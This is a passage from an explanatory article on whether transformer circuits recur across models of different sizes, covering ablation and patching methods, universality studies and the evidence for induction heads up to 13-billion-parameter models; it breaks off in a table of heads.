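# Universality of circuits across transformer models of different sizes

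## Transformer circuits and the claim that they recur

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies most current language models, including the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody specifies how the model should recall a capital city or continue a list. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how trained models do such things by studying the computations inside them.

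Researchers have traced some behaviours to small groups of parts within a model, called circuits. Most of the detailed work has been on small models. The universality claim is that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits. If it holds across sizes, a mechanism found in a small transformer may also explain a much larger one.

### What a transformer is made of

Transformers read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when it starts a paragraph. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. At the end, it produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in their models. The higher a token's logit,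 the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Between the embedding and the logits are the layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 of them, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, the feed-forward part. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, and add their results back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h for the residual stream, one layer computes:

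h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Circuit analysis of transformers is possible largely because a researcher can separate this sum into its terms and examine what one component contributed.

A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To use earlier tokens, a transformer needs attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. They run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

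A head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to that point, then compares the query with every key. The results become attention weights, which sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The head's output at position i is:

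output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V · h(j)

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, which comes from the query-key part. The matrices W_V and W_O make up the output-value part and are the same for every position the head writes to.

This division limits what a single head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because it attends to "keep" in both cases, and what it copies depends only on "keep", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in their models.

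An MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. MLPs have been harder to understand, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. The early transformer circuits consist mostly of attention heads.

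### Circuits and how researchers test them

We can represent a model's computation as a graph, with parts of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out an identifiable task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses features as nodes, meaning single neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to some property of the input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses coarser nodes, which are components such as attention heads. The choice of nodes affects what it means for a circuit to recur, since two models could pass information through similar heads while representing it differently.

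Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the main tests with an invented circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head known as a previous-token head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer's MLP responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters for this task, though real circuits are much messier.

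The simplest test is ablation. A researcher sets the head's output to zero, runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and checks whether "Prize" becomes less likely. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small and switched to mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of related prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps what is constant. To test a whole circuit, a researcher can ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

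Ablating a component may also harm the model for reasons that have little to do with the task. Activation patching gives more control. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved version. For example, if the second prompt is a pair of random words, copying in the neuron's activation from the "Nobel Peace" run restores the prediction "Prize". Copying only the head's output does not, because the neuron still receives the wrong word in place of "Peace".

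Patching in the other direction gives a different result. Copying activations from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the prediction, whether the researcher patches the head or the neuron. Patching from the working run shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching into the working run shows which are necessary to maintain it. A study that uses only one direction can miss part of a circuit.

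An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to chosen connections. In the example, a researcher could change only what the neuron receives from the head. If "Prize" then disappears, the neuron must be using the head's output directly.

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which circuit is found. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies where the model stores the language of the prompt. Two studies of two models could therefore report different circuits just because they used different prompts.

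Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take on a task only when the heads normally responsible for it are knocked out. Ablating an important head can therefore make it look minor, although Heimersheim and Nanda note that the backups usually compensate only partly.

### Where the claim came from

The idea that separately trained networks develop similar internals is older than the transformer. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks on the same photographs. The networks shared a design based on AlexNet, a well-known vision network from 2012, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same features.

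For each unit in one network, they looked in the same layer of another network for the unit whose activity correlated with it most strongly across a large set of images. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no match, especially in the deeper layers. With a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold for a match, the share of units without one was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

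A unit may have no match even though the other network represents the same feature. One network might use six units to represent human faces and another five, which leaves one unit over. To allow for this, Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit from a weighted combination of a few units in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 and 2.5 units respectively, so small groups of units seemed to represent the same features in both networks even where the individual units differed. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed or the method was too weak. They left comparisons between networks of different depths and layer sizes to future work.

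Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim in 2020. *Zoom In* made three proposals about neural networks: that features are their basic units, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called all three "deliberately speculative". They modeled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

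Olah and colleagues supported the third claim with two kinds of feature from vision networks. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps locate the edges of objects. They found both in four networks of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on a different image collection, Places365.

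There is strong evidence, at least in InceptionV1, that these neurons do what their names suggest. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) labelled more than 800 images by hand and compared the labels with one neuron's activity. They also drew artificial curves, some of which drove neurons to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. They reported curve-detecting neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail. High-low frequency detectors are perhaps more interesting because nobody was looking for them, which makes it harder to suspect that people read the feature into the network because they expected it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that researchers came across fifteen in a single layer of InceptionV1 while cataloguing its neurons.

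Still, this was weak evidence for a claim about neural networks in general, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. Both features occur in the early layers of vision networks, where Li and colleagues had also found the closest agreement, so neither result provides much evidence about deeper layers.

Olah and colleagues also saw a weakness in evidence based on correlation, such as that of Li and colleagues. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would often be active on the same images, even though they detect different features. They proposed a stricter test in which researchers would first establish what several features are, then show that those features form in many models, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They had not yet done this in 2020. They had some evidence that features recur, but the claim about circuits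 remained a conjecture.

### Why size matters

The question became more pressing once researchers turned to transformers, because the models they could analyse were much smaller than the ones people used. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could, with no more than two layers and mostly without MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. They hoped to find patterns that would apply to larger models. They found that induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, formed only in models with at least two attention layers, which showed that size can affect which mechanisms are possible.

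Studying large models directly is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, a family of ten neurons in the layer they focused on, but spent months. Better tools have since automated some of the work, but Barez and colleagues still list scale among the field's main limitations. In a large model, a computation may be spread over many components, and most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produces a single token rather than a long answer. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, likewise found that thorough analyses had succeeded mainly in small models trained for a single task such as addition, while progress in larger language models had come on narrow behaviours.

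*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the field's findings come from toy or small models. If circuits recur across models, those findings can transfer to large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, researchers will have to study each model separately, for each task.

Olah and colleagues compared the second possibility to a biology in which every species had cells with different organelles. Biologists would probably give up on studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. Neural network researchers would likewise focus on a few influential models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. At the other extreme, Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of visual features that researchers could look for in any model.

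They also allowed for a middle case in which only some lessons transfer. Bereska and Gavves later drew a related distinction between strong universality, where similarly trained models learn the same circuits, and weak universality, where the models share underlying principles but their circuits vary. Weak universality would still help researchers study a large model, since they would know roughly what to look for, but they would have to check what that model had learned.

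*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the possibility that, if small networks can learn entirely different circuits for the same task, a large language model may learn several of them at once. A circuit from a small model could then recur in a large one but explain only part of how the large model does the task.

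## What would show that two models share a circuit

A small model and a large one have different numbers of layers and heads, so a circuit cannot take exactly the same form in both. Before looking for a shared circuit, researchers have to decide what counts as the same circuit.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality claim. Its results, from small networks trained on a family of mathematical tasks, favoured the weak version. The networks followed common principles, but the features and circuits that implemented them were somewhat arbitrary.

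A single pair of similarly trained models with different circuits would refute strong universality. Weak universality is harder to test, because a researcher can describe the shared principle loosely enough to fit both models. For example, "both models use attention to find a relevant earlier word" is true of almost any two transformers. The weak claim is informative only if the shared principle is specific enough that a model could fail to fit it.

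### Levels of agreement

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels at which two models can be alike, similar to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain. Two models match at the functional level if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and at the algorithmic level if they reach those outputs by the same steps. They match at the representational level if their internal vectors contain the same information, and at the implementation level if individual components, such as heads or neurons, do the same specialised jobs in both.

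Suppose a small model and a large model both complete "Three days after Tuesday is" with "Friday", and get every question of this kind right. They agree at the functional level, but they could still use different algorithms. The small model might step forward one day at a time, through Wednesday and Thursday, while the large model converts Tuesday to the number 2, adds 3, and converts 5 back to Friday.

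Even if the small model did the same sum as the large one, the two could differ in their representations. The small model's vector for each day might also record whether that day falls on a weekend, while the large model's vector holds only the number. If the representations matched too, the models might differ only in implementation. For example, the small model might use a single attention head to bring "three" to the end of the sentence, while the large model splits the work among four.

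Agreement at a lower level does not guarantee agreement at a higher level, either. For example, both models could have a head that attends to the previous word but use it for unrelated purposes. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that similarity at each level is usually a matter of degree, from an exact formal match to a loose resemblance.

### Matching the parts of two models

Researchers usually refer to an attention head by its layer and its index within that layer. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines someone who reports that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, track noun phrases. If we retrained the model from a different random starting point, we would have no reason to expect the heads with the same indices to track noun phrases.

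This follows from the fact that a layer simply adds its heads' outputs together:

Attention(h) = head₁(h) + head₂(h) + … + headₙ(h)

The outputs of the attention heads in a layer are added together, so exchanging all the weights of heads 1 and 2 in the same layer would not change the model's output for any input. The layer number does matter, because a head can only read what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

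If indices cannot identify a shared head, something else has to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence", partly modelled on how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains:

- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are. For example, knocking them out changes both models' behaviour in similar ways.
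- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after a similar number of tokens.
- Positional: they are in the same layer or at the same relative depth. These can conflict, since layer 3 is halfway through a 6-layer model but near the start of a 24-layer one.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for instance, works together with a previous-token head.
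- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights, or their activations have a similar geometry.

Trott's functional axis concerns what a component does, so it is closer to what Gurnee and colleagues call implementation than to their functional level. Trott treats it as the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis. The other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, and differences on them are also informative. For example, if two heads do the same thing but form at different times, researchers can ask which difference between the models explains the delay. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, but Trott knows of no work comparing them on the configurational axis.

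### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The weakest evidence that two models share a circuit is that they behave the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would not reveal which algorithm a model used. This shows that models can behave the same way while using different mechanisms. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such variety, because Sun and Toneva built the algorithms in by hand.

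Similar attention patterns are better evidence, since they come from inside the model. But they only show which words a head attends to, which depends on its query-key part. Two heads can attend to the same word while their output-value parts write different things, so one might raise the probability of a word that the other suppresses.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested two models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The models had to read where two people live and then complete a sentence with the right city for one of them. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that seemed to be looking up the city. Accuracy fell by 26.6 percentage points in OLMo but rose from 49% to 86.4% in Pythia, where the heads had been interfering with the task. Most of the Pythia heads attended mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily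 to the city. Across several tasks, Xu found that heads with the expected attention pattern could be a main cause of the behaviour, a secondary cause, a mere correlate, a source of interference or irrelevant.

Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing it. If removing similar-looking heads damages the same ability in two models, the case for a shared mechanism is stronger. However, removing heads may also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the task. Xu also tested sequences such as days of the week, and in OLMo 1B the heads with the expected pattern were all in layer 0, which does the initial processing of the input. Ablating five of them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but ablating five other random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

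Two models could show similar ablation effects without sharing a circuit, just because researchers had removed something essential from both. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, then ablated each circuit and measured the effect on every task. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did, by an average of 0.7 points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seemed to need for everything.

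Matching internal connections are still stronger evidence. With path patching, a researcher can check whether one head passes information directly to another, and then look for heads in the second model with the same roles and links. Two unrelated mechanisms are less likely to share a whole chain of linked heads. But a link between two components doesn't show what information passes between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Franco and colleagues in which a head kept the same broad role across differently worded prompts but carried entirely different internal signals.

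Two circuits can also look alike because the same method found them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.23 between circuits that two different methods found for the same task in the same model, and 0.56 between circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks. Their choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

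The strongest evidence is a match in the weights, which is what Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020. Researchers have to compare what the weights do, such as which tokens a head promotes when it attends to a given token. They cannot compare the numbers directly, because models of different sizes have matrices of different shapes and may represent the same feature in different directions of the residual stream. The matching weights might be inactive on the task while another part of the model performs it, so researchers need ablation or patching as well. If developers made one model from a copy of the other, a match would still mean that the two share a mechanism, but it would not be evidence that separate training runs converge on it.

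### Shared data and training recipes

Most comparisons across sizes use models from one family. Pythia is a popular choice because its developers trained models of many sizes on the same public text dataset, the Pile, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. But if a circuit recurs in every Pythia model, the cause may be the shared data or training recipe, and testing another Pythia size does little to rule that out.

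Sun and Toneva's work suggests that this is a real concern. They designed a test of whether two models share an algorithm that does not require anyone to say what the algorithm is. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Each round makes this check once from each model's side and counts how many times the variant is closer. If the total over n rounds is s, the score is:

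congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use different algorithms, the variant should always be closer, which makes s/n equal to 2 and the score 0. If they use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only half the time, which gives a score of 1. On the hand-built models, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Sun and Toneva then applied the test to models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The average score was 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. A researcher who tested only Pythia would have seen consistent results across sizes and might have expected the same mechanism in GPT-2.

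A wider selection of models would help, but Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since developers make them for particular research or commercial purposes. Copies of a model retrained with different random seeds provide a useful baseline. Gurnee and colleagues treat a change of seed as the smallest change one can make to a model, but could match only 1–5% of neurons across seeds. If models of two sizes differ no more than two copies of the same size do, there is no reason to attribute the difference to size.

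### When several circuits explain one behaviour

Comparing "the" circuit in one model with "the" circuit in another assumes that each model has only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using identifiability, an idea from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set.

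Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fitted its activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 possible explanations of the network in total.

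Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' intermediate steps would. They found 159 such matches, including perfect ones for both algorithms, so starting from the algorithm did not show which one the network used.

In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the circuit search from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. This makes an apparent match between models weaker evidence of a shared circuit, because a researcher who can choose among thousands of valid explanations for each model has a good chance of finding two that look alike.

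These networks were MLPs far simpler than a language model. The number of explanations also fell as the networks learned more tasks at once, up to four, and language models learn many. But Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, that had to continue a repeated sequence of words. Their discovery method removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a set amount. They ran it repeatedly on new sets of words, some common and some rare, and obtained 75 circuits.

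Even when the words were about equally common, two circuits from the same model often differed. Their average overlap, calculated with Li and Subramani's measure but on connections, was 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Yet the circuits seemed to do the same thing. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Connections selected for only one group of words also helped almost as much with the other groups.

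Larger models may offer more ways to draw a circuit around the same computation, so a researcher who judged by overlap alone could mistakenly conclude that mechanisms become more varied as models grow. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

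Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for two variants of a task in the same model often fail on each other's prompts. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions. The gap is small, and the failing pairs overlapped more than the interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model, although the two studies used different methods. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a more informative test than counting shared connections. However, a circuit from one model cannot simply be run inside another, so comparisons between models have to rely on matching the roles of their parts.

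Researchers also need to test both circuits the same way. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from the components in a circuit, while others keep only the connections that the discovery method selected. Makou and colleagues found that the first, more lenient test raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Noisy controls

To show that an ablation effect is specific to the heads removed, researchers often compare it with a matched-random control. They remove the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. If this does little harm, the original effect probably depended on which heads were removed, not just on how many or from which layers.

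A control based on one random draw of heads can be misleading, as Xu (2026) found in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Pythia 1B was correct on 4.05% of prompts in a difficult induction test, and ablating the heads with the relevant attention pattern reduced this to zero. But in the original control, ablating random matched heads raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu repeated the control with eight new random draws, and accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, with an average of 8.02%. Depending on the draw, the random heads looked almost as important as the induction heads, or removing them looked like a large improvement. Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

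The control was much more stable in OLMo 1B, where eight draws gave results between 0.75% and 1.95%, compared with a normal accuracy of 1%. With one draw per model, a researcher could easily have mistaken noise in Pythia for a difference between the two models' circuits. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever the effect of a random ablation is large or in an unexpected direction.

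## Induction heads from two-layer models to 13 billion parameters

Induction heads are probably the best-studied circuit that seems to recur in transformers of very different sizes. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how they operate in a two-layer model. Olsson, Elhage and others at Anthropic then looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next.

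### How an induction head works

Suppose a two-layer model is reading a repeating list of unrelated words, "red lamp seven red lamp seven", and has to predict the word after the second "red". Ordinary English doesn't make "lamp" likely, so the only clue is that "lamp" followed "red" the first time.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream:

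| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful, since no word comes before it |
| 2 | lamp | the previous token was "red" |
| 3 | seven | the previous token was "lamp" |
| 4 | red | the previous token was "seven" |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, it computes its query from the current token, "red". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 represents "red" even though the token there is "lamp". The query matches that key, so the head attends to position 2.

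The output-value part of the head then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit for "lamp". The residual stream at that position contains information about both words. "Red" determines where the head attends, and "lamp" determines what it predicts. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

We can write the matching step as a score for how strongly the head at position i attends to position j:

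score(i, j) = W[token at i, token at j − 1]

Here W is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Researchers compute it by multiplying the embedding matrix, the previous-token head's output-value matrices and the induction head's query-key matrices. If the head performs induction, W should have large entries where the two tokens are the same. A second table, for the head's output-value part, should show that attending to a token raises that token's logit.

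Elhage and colleagues checked both predictions in a two-layer model without MLPs. Because the tables have billions of entries, the researchers summarised each one by its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues mean roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores, as expected in a table that matches or copies. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The heads also attended to the expected positions when the model was given a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The evidence comes from both weights and behaviour, but only in one very small model.

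Real induction heads are a little more complicated than the example. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of how the heads interact. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match more than one word.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper that Redwood had found the same pair of heads in two-layer models it trained itself. To test the explanation, the researchers replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution this preserved. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact single-word matches preserved about 65% and adding two-word matches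 preserved another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained even in a two-layer model.

### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, no earlier head has moved information between positions. The key at position 2 can depend only on the word "lamp" and its position, so a head cannot detect that "red" came before "lamp".

One-layer models can still copy in a cruder way. A head can attend to earlier words that often follow the current word in normal text, then make those words more likely. In the one-layer model Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying. But this method relies on general statistics about which words go together, so it doesn't help with "red lamp seven".

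Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on what one layer can do. They measure a transformer's size by multiplying its number of heads h, its embedding dimension m and the number of bits of precision p in its calculations. If a one-layer transformer performs induction correctly on every sequence of n tokens, then:

h · m · p ≥ c · n

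for some constant c. The model's size has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and can send him only one message, so the message has to contain at least k bits.

Now suppose the players combine their information into a sequence for a one-layer transformer. Bob puts a question mark before the bit of Alice's that he wants and a zero before each of her other bits. The sequence ends with another question mark. To perform induction, the transformer must output the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

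In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice can add up the terms from her tokens and send Bob the totals, and Bob can add his own terms and finish the calculation. The length of her message in bits is proportional to h · m · p. Since the message must contain at least k bits, and the sequence has 2k + 1 tokens, the transformer's size must grow in proportion to the sequence length. This argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can mix Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer takes its average.

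The theorem is about how the required size grows, and it does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of realistic size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, an embedding dimension of 768 and a maximum text length of 8,192 tokens, so even the one-layer versions were probably large enough to satisfy the bound. The evidence that ordinary one-layer language models don't learn induction comes from training them. Two layers can be enough, even with one head each and no MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer of this kind that learned the mechanism from synthetic data.

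### Identifying induction heads in larger models

Reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, which they call prefix matching. Its output must also raise that token's logit, which they call copying.

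A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens induction would select, measured on a list of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A perfect induction head would score 1. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by attending to words that usually come next. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises other logits.

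In small models without MLPs, both scores agreed well with measurements from the weights. Olsson and colleagues did not report the same check for their largest models.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, saving copies of each at intervals during training. The small models had one to six layers, and only some had MLPs. The study also included six of Anthropic's "full-scale" models, which ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads cause most in-context learning.

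Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, the gap between a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text and its average loss at the 500th. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. If the loss is 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) lower at the 500th token, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th.

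The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It went from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, then stayed about the same for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and the token-loss difference stayed low.

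The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve, and the predictions it affected were the ones one would expect. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

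This kind of evidence covers every model size, but it has other possible explanations. Induction heads need two attention layers to work together, and the models may have learned to combine layers in general at this point in training. Other mechanisms that depend on combining layers could then have formed at the same time and contributed to in-context learning.

The timing is also less precise in the large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 saved copies of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, so two events could look simultaneous because both happened between the same two consecutive copies. In the small models, the change came slightly earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and overlapped with a scheduled increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

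### Making induction heads easier to form

The second argument comes from an experiment. If in-context learning depends on induction heads, then making these heads easier to form should make it appear sooner. Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the attention heads so that each key could include information from the previous position:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and k′ⱼ is the "smeared" key. Each head learns its own α during training, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head uses ordinary keys, and when it is 0, the head uses the key from the previous position. In the earlier example, the key at "lamp" would then represent "red". A head with smeared keys can therefore perform induction without a previous-token head.

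One-layer models with smeared keys showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed it earlier than otherwise identical models with ordinary keys. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the keys and in-context learning changed as predicted.

The smeared-key experiment is still limited evidence about large models. Olsson and colleagues reported results only for smeared-key models with one or two layers, and they rated this argument as weak for large models. The experiment suggests that induction heads are the minimum a transformer needs for the improvement. A 40-layer model could also have other mechanisms, or switch to them later in training.

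### Removing the heads

The third and most direct argument uses ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time and measuring the effect on the token-loss difference.

Each ablation used two runs of the model. The first run, with the model intact, recorded where every head attended. The second set one head's output to zero and forced the other heads to keep their recorded attention patterns. This isolates what a head contributes through its output. It excludes a previous-token head's effect on where an induction head attends, because the recorded patterns preserve that effect.

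In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference, and removing most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general prediction, the earlier text helps more.

The results were less clear in small models with MLPs. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing the heads one at a time may not add up to their joint contribution. The researchers also found some exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. In the four-layer model, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads.

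Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test run takes more compute. The researchers estimate that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion would take about 10,000 times as much.

### Induction heads in a 40-layer model

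Even if induction heads exist in a large model, copying repeated text seems too simple to explain most of what the model learns from its context. The fourth argument is that some induction heads can do more than this. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
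| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
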